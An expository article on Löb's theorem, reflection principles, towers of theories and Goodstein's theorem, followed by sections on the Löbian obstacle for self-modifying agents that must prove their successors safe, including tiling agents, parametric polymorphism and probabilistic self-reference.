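PA + Con(PA) does not prove □□⊥ → □⊥, the instance of local reflection for P = □⊥. Suppose it did. The contrapositive is Con(PA) → ¬□□⊥, so PA + Con(PA) would prove ¬□□⊥. As shown in the chain for falsehood, ¬□□⊥ is equivalent to the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which that theory cannot prove by the second incompleteness theorem.

The same argument works for any sentence A in place of Con(PA). If PA + A is consistent, it does not prove □¬A → ¬A, because that implication and A together would prove the consistency of PA + A. So no single axiom that is consistent with PA can replace local reflection. An infinite list of consistency statements cannot replace it either, as long as a machine can produce the list and the list is consistent with PA. This follows from a result of Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy that Freund (2020) uses in *A mathematical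 commitment without computational strength*.

The difference is smaller for Π₁ sentences, which state that every number has some mechanically checkable property. Goldbach's conjecture and Con(PA) are examples. Local reflection proves ¬□⊥, ¬□□⊥, ¬□□□⊥ and so on, because its instances remove the boxes one at a time. Goryachev proved that every Π₁ sentence provable in PA with local reflection already follows from PA and these iterated consistency statements.

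### Towers of theories

Let T+1 be T + Con(T), let T+2 be T+1 with the axiom Con(T+1), and so on. T+ω combines the axioms of all the finite levels, like the theory in Artemov's example. It proves the consistency of T and of each finite level above it, but not its own consistency. To prove that, it would have to combine infinitely many separate results into one statement about all finite levels. We can add that statement as an axiom to get T+ω+1, and continue in the same way.

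Ordinals label the levels. They extend the natural numbers: ω comes after all of them, followed by ω+1, ω+2 and so on, then ω+ω, and much later ω² and ω^ω. Ordinals have no infinite descending sequence. *The Unprovability of Consistency* describes such a tower over ZFC and notes that it ends at the Church–Kleene ordinal. This is the first ordinal that no algorithm can represent as an ordering of natural numbers, and without such an ordering there is no mechanical description of the axioms.

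One can also add local or uniform reflection at each step. In every case, the new axioms are about proofs in earlier levels, so no level has an axiom about its own proofs.

In 1939 Alan Turing studied towers that add local reflection and showed that, for every true Π₁ sentence, some tower over PA proves it by level ω+1. This result depends on how one describes the levels, so it is not a way around incompleteness. A simplified version needs only one step. Describe the axioms of a theory as "the axioms of PA, and also 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture is false". If the conjecture is true, these are exactly PA's axioms. PA can prove that if the conjecture is false, the theory so described is inconsistent. So PA, together with the consistency statement for this description, proves Goldbach's conjecture. But to know that the description fits PA, we would already have to know that the conjecture is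 true.

Turing conjectured that his towers could prove every true sentence of arithmetic. Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962, but he also proved that the conjecture holds for towers that add uniform reflection. His proof is difficult. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, give a simpler one in three steps:

1. For every sentence φ of arithmetic, there is a computable ordering that has no infinite descending sequence exactly when φ is true.
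2. PA proves φ if we add induction along this ordering for all formulas.
3. If φ is true, a tower of uniform reflection along the ordering, with one further level, proves this induction.

Step 3 uses Löb's theorem. Let θ be the statement that each level a proves induction up to every point b before a. Working in PA, assume that PA proves θ. Level a then proves that level b proves induction up to each point c before b. Since a has uniform reflection for b, it also proves that induction holds up to every such c, which gives induction up to b. So PA proves □θ → θ, and by Löb's theorem it proves θ.

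Feferman's construction needed towers of length up to ω^(ω^(ω+1)). Pakhomov and colleagues found much better bounds. If a true sentence starts with "for all" and has 2n+1 alternating blocks of quantifiers, a tower of length ωⁿ + 1 is enough to prove it. They also showed that length ωⁿ is not always enough, even for sentences with 2n blocks.

These towers do not give us a method for discovering which sentences are true. If we do not know whether a sentence φ is true, we also do not know whether the ordering from step 1 has an infinite descending sequence, so we do not know whether to trust the tower. No single computable ordering works for every sentence, because the resulting theory would be sound and complete, contrary to the first incompleteness theorem. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that Feferman himself emphasized the limited epistemic significance of these results.

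### A theory with an axiom about its own consistency

Could we avoid the tower by adding one axiom that covers the new theory as well? We need a sentence A that is equivalent to the consistency of PA + A. This theory is consistent exactly when PA does not refute A, so the diagonal lemma gives us such a sentence:

A ↔ ¬□¬A.

PA + A then proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by the second incompleteness theorem. PA therefore refutes A.

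We can also see this from Henkin's problem. Let H be ¬A. Negating both sides of the equivalence gives H ↔ □H, so H is a Henkin sentence. Löb proved that PA proves every Henkin sentence, so PA proves ¬A. Adding A as an axiom to make the theory trust itself therefore adds the negation of a theorem.

A theory extending PA becomes inconsistent if it includes reflection for its own provability. If such a theory U contains □P → P for every sentence P, where □ stands for provability in U itself, Löb's theorem implies that U proves every P. Willard's arithmetics avoid such results only because they are so weak.

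Self-reference alone is not the problem. Pakhomov and colleagues also use the diagonal lemma to define their towers, because the formula that describes the axioms of all the levels has to mention itself. But the axioms of level x include reflection only for levels before x, whereas the new axiom in PA + A is about PA + A itself.

### Goodstein sequences

Uniform reflection also proves theorems that have nothing to do with logic. One of them concerns sequences of numbers that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944. Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible independence results for Peano Arithmetic*, define them as follows. Write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, and so on. For example, 266 becomes

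2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2.

The first step of the sequence replaces every 2 with 3 and subtracts 1. The second replaces every 3 with 4 and subtracts 1, and so on until the sequence reaches 0. Starting from 266, the next number is about 10³⁸ and the one after that is about 10⁶¹⁶.

The sequence from 3 is short: 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The sequence from 4 starts like this:

| Base | Number | In this base | With ω for the base |
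|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

This sequence does reach 0, but only after 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with more than 121 million digits.

The last column shows why every sequence reaches 0. Its entries are ordinals, which we can compare like ordinary numbers in a very large base, starting with the highest power. Changing the base does not affect the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. A sequence that never reached 0 would therefore give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. All these ordinals are below ε₀, the first ordinal after ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Gentzen also used the ordering of the ordinals below ε₀ to prove the consistency of PA.

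Kirby and Paris proved that PA does not prove "every Goodstein sequence reaches 0". The number of steps needed to reach 0 grows too fast as the starting number increases. For any algorithm that PA can prove always halts, the number of steps exceeds the algorithm's output at infinitely many starting numbers.

Goodstein had come close to a similar result. According to *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen, 2014), the first version of Goodstein's paper claimed that number theory could not prove a more general theorem, in which the base can increase by any amount at each step. The referee, Paul Bernays, pointed out that this theorem is about arbitrary sequences, so it cannot be expressed in PA. Goodstein removed the claim, although he could have solved the problem by restricting the theorem to sequences that simple programs can compute.

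### What uniform reflection adds

Let φ(x) be the formula "the Goodstein sequence from x reaches 0". For any particular n, PA proves φ(n), since one can calculate the sequence and turn the calculation into a proof. But this argument does not give a proof of ∀x □φ(x) in PA, because it assumes that every calculation ends, which PA cannot prove.

Gentzen found another way to construct these proofs. PA can prove induction up to ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), and any other fixed tower of this kind. Induction up to ω^α for a formula ψ follows from induction up to α for a more complicated formula ψ′(x), which means that for every y, if ψ holds below y, it also holds below y + ω^x. Each step adds quantifiers, so no single proof in PA covers every height. But for any starting number n, some fixed height is enough.

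The construction follows a simple recipe. Freund (2016), in *Proof Lengths for Instances of the Paris-Harrington Principle*, notes that an algorithm of a very basic kind, called primitive recursive, can use it to construct proofs about a closely related fast-growing function. PA can verify that the recipe always works, and so it proves

∀x □φ(x).

Uniform reflection for φ then gives ∀x φ(x), the statement that PA could not prove.

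Kreisel and Lévy's work independently confirms this. Freund credits them with the theorem that, over PA, uniform reflection is equivalent to induction up to ε₀ for all formulas. This is the induction that the proof of Goodstein's theorem needs.

The 1-consistency of PA is enough to prove Goodstein's theorem, without the full schema, because φ(x) states that a number with a checkable property exists. *Goodstein's Theorem and Pi^1_1 comprehension* (Taranovsky, 2006) states that the theorem is equivalent to the 1-consistency of PA, even over a much weaker theory. Uniform reflection for more complex formulas is stronger still. *Slow Reflection* (2016) cites another result of Kreisel and Lévy, that reflection for formulas with n alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "for all", never implies reflection for those with n+1.

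Local reflection, on the other hand, does not prove Goodstein's theorem. It gives □φ(n) → φ(n) for each n separately, but these instances add nothing because PA already proves every φ(n). We still have to show that no other instances of local reflection help.

Every instance of □P → P follows from PA and some true Π₁ sentence. If PA proves P, the instance is already a theorem. If PA does not prove P, then ¬□P is a true Π₁ sentence that implies the instance. So to show that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem even with every such instance added as an axiom, it suffices to show that PA cannot prove it with all true Π₁ sentences added.

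Suppose PA proves the theorem with the help of such a sentence S. (A proof uses only finitely many such sentences, which we can combine into one.) Consider an algorithm that calculates the length of a Goodstein sequence while looking for a counterexample to S, and stops as soon as it finishes either task. PA can prove that this algorithm always halts, because either S has a counterexample or all Goodstein sequences reach 0. Since S is true, the algorithm never finds a counterexample and always returns the length of the sequence. PA would then prove that an algorithm for these lengths always halts, which is impossible because they grow too fast. Freund uses the result that this argument generalizes to, that adding true Π₁ axioms to a theory never lets it prove more functions total.

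The argument also covers the higher levels of Turing's towers. If a level proves P, then by induction along the tower P follows from PA and true Π₁ sentences. If the level does not prove P, the statement that it does not is a true Π₁ sentence. So we cannot prove Goodstein's theorem by adding local reflection to PA, however many times we add it, and the theorem is a counterexample to Turing's conjecture. A single step of uniform reflection is enough to prove the theorem.

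## Agents that must prove their successors safe

A theory that contains PA cannot consistently include reflection for its own proofs. This matters for programs that may replace themselves, because such a program has to judge reasoning as strong as its own. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes an early example, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The machine searches for a new version of its own program and switches only after proving that the new version will collect more reward.

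Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied a simpler model in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agents have a goal that they either achieve or don't, and their possible actions include building a successor, which may be a modified version of themselves. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for a design that "tiles", meaning agents with that design approve successors of the same design without limit.

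### A parent and its successor

The parent reasons in a theory T, such as PA with extra vocabulary for describing the agents and their surroundings. Let S be the sentence "the goal G is achieved, or nothing of consequence happens". The second half lets an agent do nothing if it finds nothing useful to do. For any action a, we also write a for the sentence "the agent takes action a". The parent takes action a only if T proves a → S.

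Suppose the parent considers building a successor B, which uses the same theory and follows the same rule. The parent does not know what B will do. It would gain little from building B if it could work out all of B's actions in advance, so it has to reason about them all at once. It would like to argue in T as follows.

1. If the parent builds B, then B runs the program that the parent wrote for it.
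2. If B takes no action, nothing of consequence happens, so S holds.
3. If B takes an action b, then T proves b → S, because B's program acts only on such proofs.
4. If T proves b → S, then b → S is true.
5. So if B takes b, then S holds.
6. So if the parent builds B, then S holds.

Line 6 is what the parent's rule requires. Lines 1 to 3 follow from B's program, and T can verify them. The trouble is line 4, which goes from "B proved that b has an acceptable outcome" to "b has an acceptable outcome". In symbols it is

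□(b → S) → (b → S),

an instance of the reflection principle for T. By Löb's theorem, T proves this instance only if it already proves b → S. If T proved line 4 for every action b, it would therefore prove that every action is acceptable, and the rule would no longer exclude anything.

A parent that accepted everything B proves would need □P → P for every sentence P. The case P = ⊥ is Con(T), which T cannot prove if T is consistent. The parent needs only the instances about B's actions, but the same problem arises for these. Suppose B can either press a button or do nothing, and T proves that pressing it violates S. B presses the button if it finds a proof of "press → S". If there were such a proof, T would prove that B does not press the button. But B would find the proof and press the button, and T could verify this by calculation, so T would be inconsistent. Hence B never presses the button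 if T is consistent. The parent can follow this argument but cannot prove that T is consistent. It cannot prove in some other way that B leaves the button alone, because any such proof would also prove "press → S", and B would then press the button.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. The parent knows B's entire program, and both agents know the button is harmful, but the parent cannot prove that B won't press it.

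### Changing the rule or weakening the successor

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, starts with an easier case, in which a machine builds an assistant that only proves theorems. The machine is allowed to act once it has verified a sentence A. If the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine learns only that A is provable. It can ask for the proof and check it, although the outcome is already known. The same problem can arise in the machine's own reasoning, when it has a short proof that A is provable but the proof of A itself is too long to write out.

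The designer can solve both problems by letting the machine act on a proof of □A as well as on a proof of A. But the machine might prove A ∨ □A without being able to prove A, □A or any sentence □□…□A. Either half of the disjunction should be enough to act on, but the new rule applies only when the machine has proved one of the halves by itself.

A more general rule would accept an action a if it has an acceptable outcome, or if T proves that the rule accepts it. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence R with this meaning:

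R ↔ ((a → S) ∨ □R).

This rule accepts every action. T proves □R → R because □R is one of the two disjuncts of R, so by Löb's theorem T proves R. Without the other disjunct, R would be a Henkin sentence.

Another option is to give the successor a weaker theory. If the parent uses PA with uniform reflection, it can prove line 4 for a successor that uses PA. In a tower of theories like those in the previous section, each agent can trust successors from lower levels. But an agent at level 5 can have at most five generations after it. An agent at level ω can have any finite number, but its first successor must be at some finite level, which limits how many can follow. A descending sequence of ordinals is always finite, so the chain eventually ends whatever level it starts from.

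The successors also become worse at mathematics, which is the reverse of what self-improvement is supposed to achieve. For example, a parent that uses PA plus uniform reflection for PA can prove Goodstein's theorem, but its successor, which uses only PA, cannot.

### An infinite descending sequence of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe a sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which each theory proves reflection for the next, but all of them include PA. Let □ₙ stand for provability in Tₙ. The obvious definition is that Tₙ consists of PA and all the axioms

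□ₙ₊₁P → P.

No theory here has an axiom about its own proofs, but T₀ is still inconsistent. Adding 1 to every index turns any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁, and PA can prove this. So T₀ proves □₀⊥ → □₁⊥. It also has the axiom □₁⊥ → ⊥, so it proves its own consistency.

Herreshoff's solution was to add a condition to each axiom:

ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁P → P),

where ψ(n) means that n does not code a proof of a contradiction in the set theory ZF. If ZF is consistent, PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n by checking the number n. Each Tₙ therefore proves every instance of reflection for Tₙ₊₁, and an agent that uses Tₙ can approve a successor that uses Tₙ₊₁. But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, so it can no longer prove that adding 1 to the indices turns every proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁.

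To show that T₀ is consistent, suppose that it proves a false sentence. The axioms of PA are true and logic preserves truth, so the proof must use a false axiom ψ(0) → (□₁P → P). This axiom is false only if ψ(0) is true and T₁ proves a false sentence P. The same argument applies to T₁, then to T₂, and so on. So ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent. This reasoning can be formalized in PA with an added truth predicate for arithmetic, which is much weaker than ZF. If T₀ were inconsistent, this weaker theory could prove this, and therefore prove that ZF is consistent. ZF would then prove its own consistency. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too.

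The drawback is that every theory in the sequence proves that ZF is inconsistent. We can show this with Löb's theorem. Let θ be the sentence "for every n, Tₙ proves that ψ fails for some number". Working in PA, assume that PA proves θ. Each Tₙ includes PA, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves that ψ fails for some number. We now reason inside Tₙ. If ψ(n) is true, reflection for Tₙ₊₁ implies that ψ fails for some number. If ψ(n) is false, ψ fails at n. So for every n, Tₙ proves that ψ fails for some number, which is θ. PA therefore proves □θ → θ, and by Löb's theorem it proves θ.

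Choosing a different ψ does not help, because the argument does not depend on what ψ means. The construction needs ψ(n) to be true for every n, but each theory proves that ψ(n) is false for some n.

### The procrastination paradox

The procrastination paradox shows how this kind of trust can go wrong. Suppose an agent's goal is to have someone press a button at least once, at any time. At each step, the current agent can press the button or leave the decision to a successor. The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or prove that a later agent will. It trusts the successor's proofs, so it concludes that the button will be pressed either way and does not press it. Every later agent reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses the button.

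This story leads to a general theorem. Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be any infinite sequence of theories that a machine can list, each of which includes PA and proves reflection for the next. Suppose that agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will press it. By the diagonal lemma, some formula of arithmetic satisfies this definition. Inside Tₙ, consider agent n + 1:

- If agent n + 1 presses the button, then an agent after n presses it.
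- If agent n + 1 does not press the button, then Tₙ₊₁ proves that a later agent will. By reflection, a later agent does press it.

So Tₙ proves that an agent after n presses the button, and therefore agent n does not press it. This holds for every n, so nobody presses the button. But each theory has proved that someone will, so all of the theories are unsound.

The theories can still be consistent. Each Tₙ proves that some later agent presses the button, but for any particular later agent, PA can prove that it does not. In a model of Tₙ, the agent that presses the button has a nonstandard number.

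One objection, raised in the online discussion *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, is that the agents make a mistake about recursion. They show that each agent can pass the task on, but not that the process ever reaches an agent that presses the button. This can happen only if the agents can pass the task on without limit. A finite universe imposes a limit, and an agent can also set one, for example by choosing a deadline that its successors must keep.

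This correctly identifies the problem, but a deadline brings back the finite chain that tiling was supposed to avoid. Others see the paradox as evidence that the formal model leaves out something people understand. A person in the first agent's position would see at once that the task will never get done if everyone reasons this way.

The paradox depends on the goal. If the goal is to keep a reactor below a certain temperature at every step, any failure happens at a particular step. Suppose T can calculate what happens in the agents' world. The statement that the reactor never overheats is then a Π₁ sentence. Every Π₁ sentence that a consistent theory of this kind proves is true, because if it were false, the theory could also refute it by calculating a counterexample, which would make the theory inconsistent. So even the theories that wrongly prove ZF inconsistent are reliable about this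 goal. But agents that never press the button don't fail at any particular step.

### Parametric polymorphism

Benja Fallenstein's method, parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory for all the agents. It adds to PA a new constant κ, which stands for an unspecified natural number. For every formula P(κ), the new theory has the axiom

κ > 0 → (□P(κ) → P(κ − 1)),

where □ stands for provability in the new theory itself. There are similar axioms for formulas that also contain a number variable. So if κ is positive, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

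Löb's theorem does not make this theory inconsistent, because reflection depends on the condition κ > 0. If P is ⊥, the axiom becomes κ > 0 → Con, where Con is the theory's own consistency sentence. The theory doesn't prove κ > 0, so it can't use this axiom to prove Con. The theory does prove that larger values of κ imply stronger forms of consistency, such as ¬□□⊥ for κ > 1 and ¬□□□⊥ for κ > 2.

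All the axioms are true of the natural numbers, whatever value κ has:

- If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition κ > 0 is false.
- Suppose that the axioms are true when κ is n. Then every theorem P(κ) is also true when κ is n, so P(n) is true. When κ is n + 1, the new axiom for P says that if P(κ) is a theorem, then P(n) is true, and we have just shown this.

So the theory is consistent and, unlike those in the descending sequence, has no false theorems.

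The agents' rule also has to mention κ. An agent at step t takes an action only if the theory proves that the action keeps the world safe from step t to step t + κ. Its successor acts at step t + 1, after proving that its own action b keeps the world safe from step t + 1 to step t + 1 + κ. If κ is positive, the parent can use the new axiom to replace κ with κ − 1 in this result and conclude that b keeps the world safe from step t + 1 to step t + κ. The parent then only has to prove that step t is safe. If κ is 0, it only has to consider step t. In both cases the parent can approve the successor, which uses the same theory and the same rule, so the design tiles.

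Someone reasoning about the agents from outside can conclude that the world remains safe for any number of steps, because the theory's theorems are true for every value of κ. The agents know only that it remains safe for κ steps, and they cannot even prove that κ is positive. They still build successors because their rule ignores everything that happens after step t + κ.

It is hard to say what κ means to such an agent, or what it would be like to believe these axioms. The method is also limited to goals that can be divided into steps. "Someone presses the button eventually" is not such a goal, because no finite number of steps without a press counts as a failure.

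### Assertibility instead of truth

Weaver keeps the agents' theory but changes what they need to prove before they act. He adds a predicate for sentences that are "assertible", meaning that there is a perfect justification for asserting them, whether or not it is a proof in a particular formal system. We write △A for "A is assertible". His axioms include:

- A → △A
- △(A → B) → (△A → △B)
- △(A ∨ B) ↔ (△A ∨ △B)
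- △∀n A(n) ↔ ∀n △A(n)

The first axiom would be wrong for provability, but Weaver understands it constructively. To establish A, one needs a justification for A and must be able to recognize it as a justification. For the same reason, his logic does not assume that every sentence containing △ is either true or false. He also leaves out △A → A, because assuming it would mean assuming that all justifications are correct, including those that use this principle.

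Self-reference does not lead to a contradiction here. Let D be a sentence equivalent to ¬△D. If D holds, then △D follows from the first axiom and ¬△D from the equivalence, so D is false. The argument stops there because we lack the axiom △D → D, which would let us infer ¬△D and therefore D, a contradiction.

Weaver adds these axioms to a theory that extends PA, together with an axiom stating that all the others are assertible. The resulting theory proves

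□A → △A

for every sentence A, where □ stands for provability in the whole new theory. The proof goes through a derivation line by line: the axioms are assertible, and modus ponens leads from assertible sentences to assertible sentences. In this sense, the theory proves that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible, but it cannot go on to prove that it is consistent. If the original theory is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, the new theory proves neither A nor △A, △△A and so on.

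He then lets agents act on △A whenever they may act on A. This solves the problem of the assistant, because □A now implies △A. It also solves the problem of A ∨ □A, because A and □A each imply △A. If a machine proves that each instance A(n) is provable, it can infer that ∀n A(n) is assertible, even when it cannot infer ∀n A(n) itself, as with Artemov's selector proof.

None of this yet allows a machine to build a successor that acts by itself. The machine would have to approve all the successor's future decisions, not a particular sentence that the successor has proved. One could let the successor only prove theorems, or forbid the machine to rewrite the parts of its program that control its actions. To allow more than this, Weaver introduces constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with the axioms

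κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on.

Agent i may take an action if it proves that the action leads to G with κᵢ assertibility signs in front. If agent 2 takes an action, it has proved that the action leads to G with κ₂ signs. This result is therefore assertible, which adds one more sign and gives κ₂ + 1 = κ₁ signs, the number agent 1 needs. All the agents use the same theory, and the chain never has to end.

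Any finite set of the new axioms can be satisfied by ordinary natural numbers, so the whole list is consistent. But κ₁ would have to be larger than every natural number for all of them to be true. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as an unspecified, very large number and says that a solution without such nonstandard features is unlikely.

A more serious problem is that Weaver's two main results cannot both hold once he adds the constants, though he assumes they do. These results are that all theorems are assertible and that no false sentence of arithmetic is provably assertible. By combining the first n of the new axioms, the theory can prove that, for every n, "κ₁ ≥ n" is provable. If all theorems are assertible, then "κ₁ ≥ n" is assertible for every n. By the axiom for ∀, the sentence "κ₁ ≥ n for every n" is then assertible too, but it implies the contradiction κ₁ ≥ κ₁ + 1. So △⊥ is a theorem,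 and so is △G for any goal G. Repeated use of A → △A adds as many △ signs as the rule requires, so an agent may take any action. The theory without the constants does not have this problem, so the solutions for assistants are unaffected.

### Knowledge and belief without introspection

Logicians also use modal logic to describe agents, whether or not their beliefs come from formal proofs. KP means that an agent knows P, and BP means that it believes P. The usual logics have distribution and necessitation for both K and B. Many also include positive introspection (KP → KKP or BP → BBP), another name for internal necessitation.

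*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) points out that the usual logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can consider self-referential sentences, such as "If I know this sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2". Löb's theorem then applies to the operators K ("the agent knows") and B ("the agent believes"). Logics of knowledge have the axiom KP → P, so by Löb's theorem the agent would know every sentence. The usual logic of belief, KD45, has the axiom B⊥ → ⊥, meaning that agents do not believe contradictions, so by Löb's theorem the agent would believe a contradiction.

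Some of these logics imply positive introspection without listing it as an axiom. In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, it follows from KP → P and negative introspection, the principle that an agent who does not know P knows that it does not.

Ahrenbach proposes two logics that avoid Löb's theorem by giving up both kinds of introspection, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. He still requires some support for beliefs. In the stronger logic, an agent that believes P must not believe that it doesn't know P. The weaker logic requires only that such an agent not know that it doesn't know P. He rejects the requirement that agents believe that they know everything they believe, because it would bring back positive introspection for belief.

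Avoiding Löb's theorem is not enough for knowledge, however. Take a sentence D that is equivalent to "I do not know D":

1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent does not know D. Therefore the agent does not know D.
2. This is what D states, so D is true.
3. We have now proved D, so by necessitation the agent knows D, which contradicts line 1.

The argument goes back to Richard Montague and uses KP → P and necessitation but no introspection. Both of Ahrenbach's logics include these principles, so they also become inconsistent when they contain D. This is a serious problem because he insists that a logic for humanlike agents must allow self-referential sentences.

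His treatment of belief works better. Taken alone, his belief operator satisfies distribution and necessitation, excludes contradictory beliefs and lacks positive introspection (internal necessitation). Some of Rosser's provability predicates have the same properties, so this combination is consistent even with self-reference. But the operator does not describe the agents in the tiling model. Their beliefs are the theorems of a theory such as PA, and standard provability in PA satisfies internal necessitation.

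### Does the obstacle matter?

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff claim that a natural formal model of a self-improving AI fails, and that their own ways around the Löbian obstacle are not satisfactory designs. They do not claim that the obstacle will prevent anyone from building such an AI. The model may fail only because it is too simple.

Some critics argue that the difficulty comes from a mistaken idea of trust. An agent that acts on proofs in T already relies on T, although it cannot prove that T is sound. It could rely on a successor in the same way, accepting P when the successor proves P, without first proving that everything the successor proves is true. By the tiling model's standard, an agent does not even trust itself, which the critics take as evidence that the standard is wrong.

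This is a good answer for an assistant that reports its proofs, because the agent can follow a rule that lets it accept them. But a parent must decide whether to build a successor before the successor has proved anything. The parent's rule for actions requires a proof that building the successor leads to an acceptable outcome, and that proof needs line 4.

A designer who believes that T is sound could add an exception to the rule, allowing the parent to build any successor that uses T and acts only on proofs of b → S. The designer's judgement then replaces line 4. The exception covers only successors with the same theory and rule, so the agents could become faster or better at finding proofs but could not approve an improvement to the theory. They would still have to verify that the successor's program follows the rule.

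Hibbard objects to basing agents on proofs at all. He attributes the recent success of AI to a shift from logic to statistical learning, and cites Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter's argument that logical reasoning is much less efficient for systems that interact with the real world. He also thinks that a proof's conclusion about the world is no more certain than a statistical estimate, because the proof depends on assumptions about which observations are likely and on whether the agent's memory is reliable.

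This is a strong objection to the tiling model as a description of actual AI systems, but it does not explain why an agent should trust a successor that reasons the same way. That question also arises for agents that use probabilities.

Hibbard also argues that agents don't need theories about infinitely many numbers. He estimates that the universe can have at most 2^(10^124) states over the next trillion years. In a theory about a finite domain, "for every x" abbreviates a long list of cases, so a calculation can decide every sentence. Such a theory is consistent and complete, and it cannot express a statement about all possible proofs, so he concludes that the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

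No agent could carry out calculations of this size. Hibbard accepts that agents would have to search for ordinary proofs instead and would sometimes fail to find them. But a parent then has to judge proofs it has not checked, as before. For any particular n, PA can prove that its proofs with at most n symbols have true conclusions, by the same method that proves consistency up to a bound. A parent could use this to trust a successor that acts only on such proofs. But if the parent's own proof needs more than n symbols, each successor must have a lower limit than its parent, and the chain again ends.

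## Self-trust based on probability or testing instead of proof

The agents in the previous section act only on proofs. An agent that works with probabilities could instead build a successor once it considers the successor very likely to be safe. Löb's theorem is less of a problem for such an agent, because the theorem's proof fails when "has a probability of at least 99%" replaces "provable".

### Why Löb's proof stalls

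Let T be a theory that includes PA and has an extra symbol Pr for an agent's own probabilities. All theorems of T have probability 1. Could "has a probability of at least 99%" replace □? It would have to satisfy the derivability conditions, but distribution already fails. Suppose the agent assigns these probabilities:

- A and B are both false: 0.9%
- A is true and B is false: 0.9%
- A and B are both true: 98.2%

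A then has a probability of 99.1%. So does A → B, which is false only if A is true and B is false. But B has a probability of only 98.2%. Each time modus ponens is used, the conclusion's chance of being false can be as high as the sum of the two premises' chances of being false.

We can keep these errors small by starting from higher probabilities, but Löb's proof then stalls at another point. Suppose T proves Pr(A) ≥ 0.99 → A, and let L be a sentence for which T proves

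L ↔ (Pr(L) ≥ 0.99 → A).

Now follow Löb's proof inside T:

1. Assume that Pr(L) ≥ 0.995.
2. An agent that knows its own probabilities approximately can then be almost certain that Pr(L) ≥ 0.99. Say it gives this a probability of at least 0.999.
3. L and "Pr(L) ≥ 0.99" together imply A. The errors add up to at most 0.005 + 0.001, so Pr(A) ≥ 0.994.
4. By the hypothesis, A is true.

So T proves Pr(L) ≥ 0.995 → A. The next step in the original proof is to derive L, but L requires A to follow from Pr(L) ≥ 0.99, and we haven't shown this when Pr(L) is between 0.99 and 0.995. Choosing a number closer to 0.99 in step 1 narrows this gap but never closes it. To close it, the agent would have to know exactly which side of 0.99 its probability is on, which is a form of internal necessitation.

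Exact self-knowledge of this kind leads to contradictions even when modus ponens adds no error. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows this for the principle that if A has probability 1, then so does "A has probability 1". Take a sentence λ that is equivalent to Pr(λ) < 1. If λ had probability 1, then by the principle "Pr(λ) = 1" would have probability 1 too. Since Pr(λ) = 1 implies ¬λ, ¬λ would also have probability 1, which is impossible if λ does. So Pr(λ) < 1, which is equivalent to λ. This proves λ, so λ has probability 1, which is a contradiction.

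Löb's theorem itself, not just its proof, fails when "is provable" is replaced by "has a probability of at least 99%". Suppose T proves that ¬⊥ has probability 1 and that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. T then proves that ⊥ has probability 0, so it proves Pr(⊥) ≥ 0.99 → ⊥, but if T is consistent, it doesn't prove ⊥. As with Rosser's predicate, proving this implication gives no assurance that T is consistent.

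In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They add that he did not show that any agent design tiles. Showing this requires probabilities that can consistently refer to themselves, and an agent that uses them to make decisions.

### Probabilities that refer to themselves

MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced a way to construct such probabilities, due to Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on AI safety.) By Tarski's theorem, a language like that of PA cannot define its own truth predicate. Christiano and his coauthors showed that it can have a symbol for its own probability function, if the function is allowed a tiny uncertainty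 about its own values. For every sentence A and all rational numbers a and b, their function satisfies this reflection principle:

if a < Pr(A) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(A) < b") = 1.

If the probability of A is 0.3, the agent is certain that the probability is between 0.29 and 0.31, and also between 0.2999 and 0.3001. But the agent need not be certain that it is exactly 0.3.

The sentence "The probability of this sentence is below 0.3" has only one consistent probability, 0.3. If its probability were 0.29, the agent would be certain that the probability is below 0.3, so the sentence would have probability 1. If it were 0.31, the agent would be certain that the probability is not below 0.3, so the sentence would have probability 0. At 0.3, the agent gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that the value is slightly below 0.3.

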